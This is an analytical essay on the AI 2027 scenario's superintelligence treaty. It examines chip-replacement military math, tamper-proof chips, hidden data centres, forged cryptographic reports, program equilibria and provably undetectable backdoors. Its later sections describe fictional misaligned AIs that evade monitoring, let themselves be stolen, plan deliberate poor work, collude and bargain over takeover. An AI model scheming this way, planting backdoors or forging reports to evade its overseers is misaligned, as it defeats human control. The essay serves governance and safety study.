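The story is inconsistent about which AIs the chips can run. In July they can run only Consensus-1, but in August they can run "treaty-compliant AIs", and in 2029 people still take advice from a successor to Safer-4 that keeps evolving. These accounts can be reconciled only if the chips also accept other AIs that comply with the treaty. That would be more practical, but someone would have to judge whether each new AI complies, and a mistake could let a hostile one run on the chips.

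### Who would win at each stage

Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate the plan with a country that defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete. That country has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI and all of its adversary's infrastructure. Suppose that computing power measures fighting power and that each side starts with 1 unit. The defector commands 0.7 units and faces 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. When the sides start equal, a defector is outmatched once even one of its chips has been replaced.

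In the slowdown ending the sides are far from equal, since OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. With 30 percent of its chips replaced, America still commands 3.5 units against 2.5, made up of 1.5 units of its own new chips and China's 1. It becomes the weaker side only above 40 percent. In general, if the defector has *k* times its rival's computing power and has replaced a fraction *r* of its own chips, it is weaker than its opponents when

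*k*(1 − *r*) < *kr* + 1, which means *r* > (*k* − 1) / (2*k*).

The threshold is 25 percent for a twofold advantage and 45 percent for a tenfold one. It never reaches 50 percent, so a bare majority of new chips is always enough.

| Share of chips replaced | Defector with an equal rival | America defects with a fivefold lead | China defects against that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 against 1 | 5 against 1 | 1 against 5 |
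| 30% | 0.7 against 1.3 | 3.5 against 2.5 | 0.7 against 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 against 1.4 | 3 against 3 | 0.6 against 5.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 against 1.5 | 2.5 against 3.5 | 0.5 against 5.5 |
| Two thirds | 0.33 against 1.67 | 1.67 against 4.33 | 0.33 against 5.67 |

The replacement mainly restrains America, because China could not win at any stage. The formula for an American attack doesn't include the share of chips China has replaced, since all of China's chips, old and new, would resist one. Replacing China's chips at the same pace as America's therefore does little to protect China. If the factories sent all the early chips to America, it would reach 40 percent about a sixth sooner. Until then, DeepCent-2 has to rely on something outside this calculation, such as China's nuclear weapons.

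A surprise attack could erase a bare majority. With half its chips replaced, America could match the opposing force by destroying 1 of that force's 3.5 units in a first strike. With two thirds replaced, it would need to destroy more than 60 percent of the opposing force. This may be why the two AIs want a large majority on both sides.

The weakest assumption is that computing power measures fighting power. Suppose that a tenth of America's chips run its weapons and communications and account for half its fighting power. If America replaces those chips first, it passes the threshold with 10 percent of the work done. If it replaces them last, it could still win with 70 percent of its chips replaced.

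The chips inside the weapons also matter, because a government planning to defect could disconnect its robots from the internet and fight with machines that Consensus-1 cannot reach. In the story, large AIs in data centres control the new robots over the internet, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller AI in its own body. These smaller AIs can do only simple jobs, which might include shooting at a data centre.

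### How long the replacement would take

In the story, replacing all the chips takes several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing power, estimated in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If that growth is steady, total capacity doubles at the same rate. If every new chip also complies with the treaty, compliant chips make up half of all capacity after about nine months, even if nobody scraps an old chip.

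The stock has recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Share of capacity that is new | If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year | If it triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 40% | 6.7 months | 5.6 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.6 months |
| Two thirds | 14.4 months | 12 months |

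At the slower rate, 14 percent of capacity would be new after two months. This roughly fits the story, in which the new chips are a "significant minority" by October. But if America relied on growth alone, it would not reach 40 percent until early 2029, so it could win a war against China for about half a year after the factories converted. To replace the chips within several months, both countries would have to scrap working chips or expand production much faster than anyone does now.

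The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs that it may be slowing further. If it fell to 1.5-fold a year, replacing half the capacity would take about 20 months. But superintelligent designers might make each new chip much more powerful, so the new chips' share of capacity would rise faster than their share of the total number. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of its AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled.

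Waiting for the stock of chips to grow is also much cheaper than scrapping old chips, because the countries would have bought most of the new ones anyway. Baker, Kulp and colleagues calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Replacing them all at the same price would have cost over $450 billion, and the stock would be far larger by 2028.

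The two countries also differ in how many chips they can make. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. If China cannot make enough of the new chips, it will have to install chips from factories that its rival controls or protects. Inspecting those factories will then be as important as inspecting the data centres.

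### A chip that runs only one AI

AI 2027's note on verification refers to a real proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can monitor all data and instructions passing in or out and block work that breaks the agreed rules.

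If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside. It can also blow microscopic fuses, which makes the chip useless. The circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely and disable a rival's data centres. The chips would also need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and would stop working without them. Several governments could share control of the rules, so no single country could change them.

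A chip for Consensus-1 would have an easier task in one respect than a FlexHEG, which might have to decide whether an unfamiliar program breaks a rule. The treaty-compliant chip could compare the AI being loaded with an approved copy. But if Consensus-1 is to keep learning, the chip must accept changes to it, and someone must have the authority to approve them. Petrie and colleagues would give governments that authority. The AIs in the story want a treaty that no later order can override, so they could not let governments approve a change that weakened the treaty.

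Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect high physical security and good verification methods to take several years. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the field and interviewed 18 experts, are more doubtful about security features built into AI chips. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced features that let a chip prove what software it is running, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made, so a serious mistake could mean replacing millions of chips again.

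Few people were working on these problems in early 2025. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. Replacing 4 million chips, as in their example, would cost at least 8,000 times as much as all these grants together.

Safer-4 could speed up the design work. Its copies think at 40 times human speed, so each could do four years of thinking in about five weeks. But engineers would still have to build the enclosures and physically attack them to see whether they held, and each failure would mean making and testing another version. In the story, about a month passes between the agreement and the conversion of the factories. That is plausible only if much of this work was already done, perhaps as part of the verification technology that both countries were developing in 2027.

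Baker and colleagues see more promise in separate monitoring devices, at least in the near term. A network tap would record samples of the data passing between chips, and other sensors would measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could then check whether the readings match the work the owner has declared. Some of these devices could be added to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also lists retrofitted hardware and changes to a chip's built-in software as options. Retrofits would let the two countries bring old chips under the treaty without waiting for factories to make replacements.

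However, a monitoring device can only report a violation, while AI 2027's plan depends on chips that resist violations. If a defector's data centres had sensors but still ran its old AI, the other side would get a warning, but the defector would keep all its power. The calculation about the civil war holds only for chips that the defector can no longer use.

Random inspections can catch some kinds of tampering. If 1 percent of the chips contained a hidden change, inspectors who took apart 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, whether there were a million chips or a hundred million. If only one chip in 100,000 contained the change, they would need to take apart about 300,000 for the same chance, but so few altered chips would add little to a defector's power.

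Sampling is much less useful against a flaw that the designers put in every chip, because an inspector who doesn't recognise the flaw will pass the whole batch. Inspectors could also compare scans of the finished chips with the published design, though Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory had followed the design, so DeepCent-2 would still have to find any trick that Safer-4 had hidden in it.

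(A sound chip would also guarantee only that Consensus-1 was running, and whether Consensus-1 has the goals its designers agreed on is a separate problem.)

### Hidden data centres and secret factories

Each side in the story expects the other to hide some data centres. AI 2027 argues that this matters little because AI research depends on computing power. A hidden cluster with 5 percent of the original computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast. If a treaty switched off all the declared chips, even a small hidden cluster would eventually give its owner an advantage. But if the declared chips stay on and run the new AI, a hidden cluster has to compete with that AI and avoid being found by it.

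Hiding even 5 percent of a country's computing power may be harder for America than for China. By September 2026, Epoch AI had mapped an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, an average of about half a percent per site. China, with 10 percent of the world total, could hide 5 percent of its capacity at one site of that size, while America, with 70 percent, would need seven. But America's hidden chips would be more dangerous. If OpenBrain hid a tenth of its computing power, the hidden portion would be half as large as DeepCent's total, so China needs much more accurate checks than America does.

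A government could hide its AI work by putting a data centre underground or under water, disguising it as another kind of building, or spreading the work over many small sites. Baker and colleagues point out that each method requires accomplices, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to its first Gemini models. By 2028 in the story, AIs do all the research and direct the factories, so a secret project would need far fewer people. Inspectors would have to rely more on tracking each chip from the factory onwards.

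Some risks from a hidden AI do not depend on how much computing power it has. When OpenBrain's researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), which would probably destroy the biosphere. A hidden copy of an AI like that could threaten everyone even if it couldn't win a war. DeepCent-2 might even want to keep one as insurance in case Safer-4 cheated.

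This is one reason a treaty to stop superintelligence needs much stricter limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training above a set amount of computation. It would also ban anyone from keeping, outside monitored sites, chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, the coalition would restrict some AI research too. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will does not yet exist.

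The AIs' deal can tolerate a larger hidden stock of chips than a treaty banning superintelligence could. Such a treaty fails if one secret project succeeds, but under the AIs' deal, superintelligence already exists and both sides give most of their power to Consensus-1, which only has to stay well ahead of its hidden rivals. For the same reason, the deal can tolerate the error margins in Baker and colleagues' sensors, which might miss a small amount of undeclared work.

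Secret factories are a more lasting problem than secret stockpiles. If one side hides 5 percent of the world's computing power and adds nothing to it while the total doubles every nine months, the hidden share falls to about 0.6 percent after 27 months. A secret factory that grew as fast as the legal ones would keep the hidden share at 5 percent. Petrie and colleagues accept that any country able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unguarded ones. They think an agreement would probably require monitoring all the relevant factories and keeping an international register of powerful chips.

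Petrie and colleagues also estimate when countries would want to stay in this kind of agreement. In their model, it is stable if a defector has at most a 75 percent chance of winning, uncontrolled AI development carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and victory is at most about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. At these limits, if losing is worth nothing, defecting is worth about the same as staying in (0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01).

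That limit of 1.5 fits governments better than DeepCent-2. Suppose the deal gave DeepCent-2 a sixth of the resources of space, in line with China's share of the two sides' computing power. If it valued resources linearly, winning everything would be six times as good as the deal, and it would defect if its chance of victory were above about 19 percent. A hidden tenth of China's chips would be less than 2 percent of the two sides' combined computing power, which should not be enough to tempt DeepCent-2. A secret factory that went undetected for years might make enough chips to do so.

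### How much depends on cryptography

Inspectors cannot watch every chip all the time, so most of these proposals have each chip record what it has run. The chip signs the record with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the private key should require solving a mathematical problem too hard for any computer.

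If an AI could solve that problem, a hidden data centre running an old AI could send reports that appeared to come from Consensus-1. The forger might also sign a false update and load a different AI onto the treaty's own chips. In designs where chips need a regular licence to keep working, a government that could forge licences could keep its banned data centres running.

Recent tests of AI systems have shown that this is a practical concern. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had independently exposed flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before any AI found them. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, newer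 methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

The statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that AI chips use. Newer schemes are not necessarily safe either. Researchers at Anthropic had already used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use.

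A treaty's chips would be harder to fix than a website. Some of the software that starts a chip is in memory that nobody can rewrite, so if that software relies on a broken signature scheme, the only remedy may be a new chip. Engineers could update the rest, but the chip checks each update's signature using the same kind of scheme, so a forger could install a false update before the real one arrived. Requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics would reduce the danger, because a forger would have to break both schemes.

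The weaker AI has more to fear from such a discovery. Safer-4 has far more computing power, so it is more likely to find a weakness first and would have good reason to keep it secret. It could then agree to generous terms, knowing it could forge the reports meant to hold it to them. DeepCent-2 couldn't rule this out by studying the mathematics, since failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that there is none.

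Physical checks avoid this problem because an inspector who counts chips and takes some apart does not have to trust a signature. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips, then rely more on the chips' own reports as tamper-resistant designs became available. This order would also be safer for DeepCent-2, at least until America had replaced more than 40 percent of its chips.

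## Checking the code of a jointly designed AI

Chips that run only Consensus-1 protect neither side unless both know what Consensus-1 will do. Before giving up its power, each AI has to check that Consensus-1 has the goals they agreed on and will keep them through later orders and retraining. Each also has to check that Consensus-1 contains no hidden trigger, such as a radio signal known to only one designer, that would make it serve that designer alone.

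### How reading code can replace trust

Game theorists have found a setting in which players who can read each other's code do not need to trust each other. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which a player who defects gains 1 point and makes the other player lose 2.

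| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
| You defect | You get 3, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even in a game played once.

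Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can stabilise any outcome the players could reach, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Two AIs that read each other's code could therefore enforce almost any division of space, fair or unfair. They could also fail to cooperate at all, because two programs that always defect are stable too.

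Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will both defect if their code differs at all, even by a comment that has no effect on what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could not cooperate in this way because different companies built them.

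Consensus-1 solves part of the problem, because both countries install the same program and can compare their copies bit by bit. The chips ensure that the program they compared is the one that runs. But comparing copies doesn't reveal what the AI will do, whereas anyone can see what Tennenholtz's program will do because it is only a few lines long. If Consensus-1 contained a hidden trigger, both copies would contain it and would still match.

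### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues replace the exact match with a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its system of logic is sound, nobody can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that defects.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, although each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system of mathematics can prove that "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of X, each would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. Anyone can prove this from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem there is then a proof of X, and the FairBots find it and cooperate, even if their programmers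 used different languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 points by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also checking that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

Real programs have limited time to look for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search only proofs up to a set length. One of these programs cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If it searches only proofs of up to 10 characters, a program that always defects can exploit it, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

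When two of these trusting programs meet, both defect if they can search long enough for proofs. Each would defect if it found a proof that both defect, and by Löb's theorem this guarantees that they do. Programs that defect unless they find a proof of cooperation do better against each other. DeepCent-2 should likewise refuse any design it cannot verify, though it will then also turn down some honest ones.

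*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that needs no proofs and can handle programs that are hard to interpret. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates if the simulated program does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain, which ends after 20 runs on average. This works for one simple choice, but Consensus-1 would make far too many choices for either designer to simulate them all.

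### When only one side can read the code

Most AIs would know something about each other's code without knowing all of it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when successful programs became more common. They warn that AIs that are supposed to check each other for humans could use the same information to collude.

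Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, so it may understand DeepCent-2's code without being understood in return. In the extreme case, DeepCent-2 can tell nothing about Agent-5's program, so its choice cannot depend on whether Agent-5 will defect. Under the payoffs above, Agent-5 then gets 3 by defecting against a cooperative DeepCent-2 and only 2 by keeping the deal. DeepCent-2 can foresee this, so it defects too, and the deal fails even though Agent-5 can read DeepCent-2's code.

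A proof could narrow the gap, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theorems in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. DeepCent-2 could similarly ask Agent-5 for proofs about Consensus-1 and check them, even if it might never have found them itself. The hard part would be stating what to prove. A theorem that Consensus-1 "gives DeepCent-2 its share" means little until someone has defined a share with mathematical precision, and the definition would have to cover things that neither AI has yet discovered.

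### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of hidden trigger can defeat any practical inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few minor details of an application so that the model approves it. The bank doesn't have the key and sees a model that works normally.

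They prove two results, both for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The first applies to every classifier, but assumes the bank can only try inputs and look at the answers. The company adds a procedure that overrides the model's decision whenever an application carries a digital signature made with the company's key. If standard signature schemes are secure, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. But an expert who read the model's code might notice the extra procedure.

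The other result holds even if the bank can examine the whole model and its training data, but it covers far fewer models, only networks whose single hidden layer has weights that the trainer picks at random and never changes. The cheating company follows the prescribed training method exactly, except that it picks numbers that only look random. To tell them from random ones, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version because the company activates it by adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees the same input before and after can work out the key.

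A designer of Consensus-1 could use the signature method to hide a trigger from anyone who only tested the AI's behaviour. If the trigger were a single 128-bit number, trying every possible number, at a trillion a second, would take about ten billion billion years.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must have fixed random weights and compress its input. The later layers must keep small changes small and large changes large, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Large language models do not meet these conditions, since training adjusts all their layers.

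The backdoor in these deeper networks lets its owner change an input substantially while the output hardly moves. Even with unlimited computing power, no one could reliably distinguish an altered network from an honest one. Honest networks also contain such pairs of inputs, but the backdoor's owner knows where to find some. In one test on a layer that compressed 100 numbers to 10, the planted change moved the output by less than a billionth. Without the owner's key, the best of three search methods only got the movement down to 0.03. For a backdoor as strong as the one tested, the guarantee against unlimited computing power no longer holds, though Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would probably still fail to detect it. They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can produce stronger attacks than the owner can.

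None of these proofs covers a system like Consensus-1, which would make plans and act on them. But they show that good behaviour in tests, and in some cases full access to the weights, cannot rule out a trigger. A weaker AI can use these methods too, because hiding a key takes far less work than finding one. So Safer-4 and Agent-5 also have reason to fear what DeepCent-2 might put into the joint design.

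### Finding a trigger, or removing it unseen

How hard a backdoor is to find depends on how it was planted. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns from those examples to recognise the trigger. An inspector with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn to recognise the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard for the inspector to learn, the model could not have learned it either.

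Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to answer with a fixed hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. The attack and the inspector's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when the secret was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This would help DeepCent-2 less than it seems. The inspector needs examples of the trigger in use, and Agent-5 has no reason to use its trigger before it can win. Kaneko's proof also does not cover backdoors that a designer writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers.

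Another approach is to remove a backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of its inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is very unlikely to be wrong. A question designed to set off the fault never reaches the program in its original form.

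They prove versions of this for prediction tasks with a simple mathematical structure, such as those where the right answer is close to a linear function. A decision about how to run a country or divide a galaxy has no such structure, and nobody knows how to break it into random questions and recover the right decision from the answers.

### What joint design adds

The bank in the 2022 example buys a finished model, but the AIs in the story build one together, so they have defences the bank lacks. They can agree on the training data and the training code, and then both run the code.

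The two AIs can also choose the random numbers together. Each side seals a secret number. They then open both, add them, and use the sum to generate all the random numbers the training needs. Neither side can control the sum as long as it had to choose before seeing the other's number. This would block the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, as well as the 2022 ones hidden in random weights, because both involve tampering only with the randomness. If the AIs distrust digital seals, they can use physical ones.

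Each side could then check the result by repeating the training, but this is difficult because computers round off numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and across a large training run these differences produce different models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) solves this by fixing the order of every operation. It provides a model with all its data and intermediate versions, and anyone can repeat any step of the training on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. *OVIG* (2026) cautions that exact repetition is difficult to combine with training methods optimised for speed, and that mathematical proofs of correct training still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

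The side with less computing power would take longer to check the training. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent has a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power. If OpenBrain used all of its own to train Consensus-1 in a month, DeepCent would need five months to repeat every step. It could check a random sample of steps instead, but it might miss a few altered ones.

Repeating the training shows only that both sides followed the agreed method. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that verified training works if an outside company supplies only computing power, but that the problem is considerably harder if the company also supplies the expertise. Agent-5 would supply much of the expertise behind Consensus-1. It could propose a training method whose steps all look reasonable but which produces an AI that favours Agent-5. DeepCent-2 could run that method itself and get an identical file, but the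 AI would still favour Agent-5.

### Making the goals permanent

The 2022 paper also bears on whether Consensus-1's goals would last. Developers usually retrain a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve performance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent. The two AIs might use something like this to protect Consensus-1's duty to enforce the treaty. They could not use it on the whole system if Consensus-1 is to keep learning. It also would not stop someone from replacing the weights by other means, so the chips have to reject any unapproved AI.

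The same technique would protect a backdoor or an honest mistake. Engineers can repair ordinary software when they discover a fault after release. But if the treaty takes precedence over later corrections, both AIs have to find every serious fault before they switch Consensus-1 on.

### Goals that an AI changes or fakes to win trust

The two AIs could try to avoid this problem by changing themselves instead of building a successor. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might give itself new goals because others would then treat it better. If others can see that it has changed its goals so that it hates breaking its word, they can believe its promises, and it does better even by its old goals.

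In the game above, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1 point. An AI that gave itself a penalty of more than 1 point for cheating would prefer to cooperate. Miller and colleagues list three conditions for an AI to change its goals in this way. The AI must expect to do better by its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An AI far more powerful than everyone else does not meet the second condition. Agent-5 may have some reason to make itself trustworthy while China's weapons can still hurt it, but that reason weakens as its lead grows.

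An AI that can convincingly pretend to have changed gets the same benefit while giving up less. It could also really change its goals but hide a mechanism to restore the old ones later. Miller and colleagues introduce the idea with a story in which an AI searches its own code for such a mechanism, because it fears that its former self planted one and altered its memory. If an AI cannot be sure of its own goals, a rival inspecting it from outside would have even more reason to doubt them.

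The ability to change goals also makes reputation less useful. An AI that breaks a promise can change itself again to win back trust, so it loses less by cheating. A successor built from scratch has no earlier goals to return to, which is one advantage of Consensus-1. But either designer could build in a mechanism that switches the successor's goals later, so the other still has to look for one.

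### How well anyone can read a neural network

All these checks would be easier if researchers could identify a neural network's goals by examining it, which is an aim of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers have worked out how some tiny networks add numbers, and they can train probes to detect certain kinds of activity inside larger ones. In 2026 Kaneko could reconstruct some planted triggers in mid-sized language models, using labels from an existing method for finding triggers, but needed more examples as the triggers became more complicated. Reconstructing a planted trigger is also a much narrower task than identifying all of a system's goals, since the inspector already knows what kind of behaviour to look for.

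AI 2027 assumes that superhuman AIs will largely solve the problem of understanding neural networks in late 2027. Agent-4 first runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks and turns what those networks do into understandable programs. It then finds out which techniques still work on larger networks, and finally applies them to itself. Even Agent-3 cannot decode Agent-4 in this way, and OpenBrain's probes give too many false alarms to settle whether Agent-4 is plotting. Agent-4's success goes far beyond the real research of 2026, and it is one of the largest technical assumptions behind the AIs' deal.

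### The weaker AI's problem in the race ending

Agent-4 rewrites much of the network that becomes Agent-5 as readable, though very long and obscure, code. If the AIs built Consensus-1 the same way, DeepCent-2 could inspect it more easily, tracing parts of its reasoning as a programmer would and asking for proofs about them.

But OpenBrain's staff can read all of Agent-5's code and still cannot understand it. DeepCent-2 is much more capable than they are, but Agent-5 has an even larger advantage in designing AI. Agent-5 has also already fooled OpenBrain with a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, so DeepCent-2 would have to build its own tools. This supports Gatlen Culp's doubt that a much weaker AI could verify its partner's work.

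DeepCent-2's best defence is to insist on a design in which it can explain every part, as Beijing could have done in the slowdown ending. It could also demand a proof it can check for each component, even if that made Consensus-1 slower. Agent-5 is patient enough that it might accept. This defence works only while DeepCent-2 can still risk refusing. If refusing meant a fight it expected to lose, it might accept a design it only half understood.

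### A chain of checks in the slowdown ending

Safer-4 is the stronger designer in the slowdown ending, but DeepCent-2 may be better prepared to inspect its work. OpenBrain's researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability, using methods that humans can at least partly understand. By January 2028, DeepCent knows what they discovered about Agent-4, but it is unclear from the story whether it also obtained the methods. Even if it did, DeepCent-2 would have little time to use them, because factories start switching to the new chips about a month after the deal. The two AIs could finalize the chip's design first and keep checking Consensus-1's software, but only if the chip did not depend on details they had yet to settle.

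The Americans cannot check Consensus-1 directly, so they have to rely on a chain of AIs. Humans can follow Safer-2's reasoning, Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's, and Safer-3 helps to establish that Safer-4 is aligned. Safer-4 then has to judge Consensus-1, including anything DeepCent-2 contributed. If each of these four checks were 95 percent reliable and their errors were independent, all four would succeed about 81 percent of the time. A mistake at any point could put the wrong goals into an AI designed to resist correction, and the White House could learn of the mistake only from the AIs that had made it.

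## The 2026 follow-up scenario: a three-way deal with an escaped AI

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down without resistance. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* assumes that an AI this capable would resist. It also gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind. Steven Veld wrote the scenario during a research fellowship with the project and published it in January 2026.

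The changes lead to two bargains. In October 2027, Agent-4 allies with Deep-1, DeepCent's misaligned AI, which replaces the DeepCent-2 of AI 2027. In December, they agree to divide space with Elara-3, an aligned AI built by Elaris.

### The merger of Agent-4 and Deep-1

In September Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may find it out. It could escape on its own, but it would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no excuse if anyone caught it. It would rather reach China, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent has Deep-1 study the copy and warns it about American tricks. Deep-1 evades DeepCent's monitoring and starts talking to Agent-4.

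In replies to readers, Veld says Deep-1 would probably not get far if it tried to learn from Agent-4 without giving it anything in return. Agent-4's weights are hard to decipher, and importing large parts of them might change Deep-1's own goals. If Deep-1 put copies of Agent-4 to work as researchers, the copies would realise what was happening and deliberately do poor work. Agent-4 therefore offers Deep-1 either full cooperation or none.

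This ultimatum is not entirely believable. If Deep-1 refused, Agent-4 would have to escape alone, which it wanted to avoid, so it might do better to accept a smaller role. Veld is unsure which AI has the stronger bargaining position. But Deep-1 has little time to test the threat. It is almost certain to lose to whichever American AI prevails, because the United States has more computing power and AIs now do most of the research.

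Deep-1 accepts, and the two AIs form something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working together throughout DeepCent's research. Unlike the AIs in AI 2027, which are replaced by a joint successor called Consensus-1, these two remain separate and keep their own goals, so each still has a reason to betray the other.

### How mutual dependence holds the alliance together

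Veld writes that the best policy for each AI is to cooperate while that helps and to defect once it can seize power alone. The alliance lasts because neither AI ever reaches that point.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose two allies have a chance *Q* of taking over the world together, and one of them expects a share *s* of the proceeds. If it turned on its partner now, it would take over alone with probability *D*. An AI with linear values should stay loyal as long as

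*s*·*Q* > *D*.

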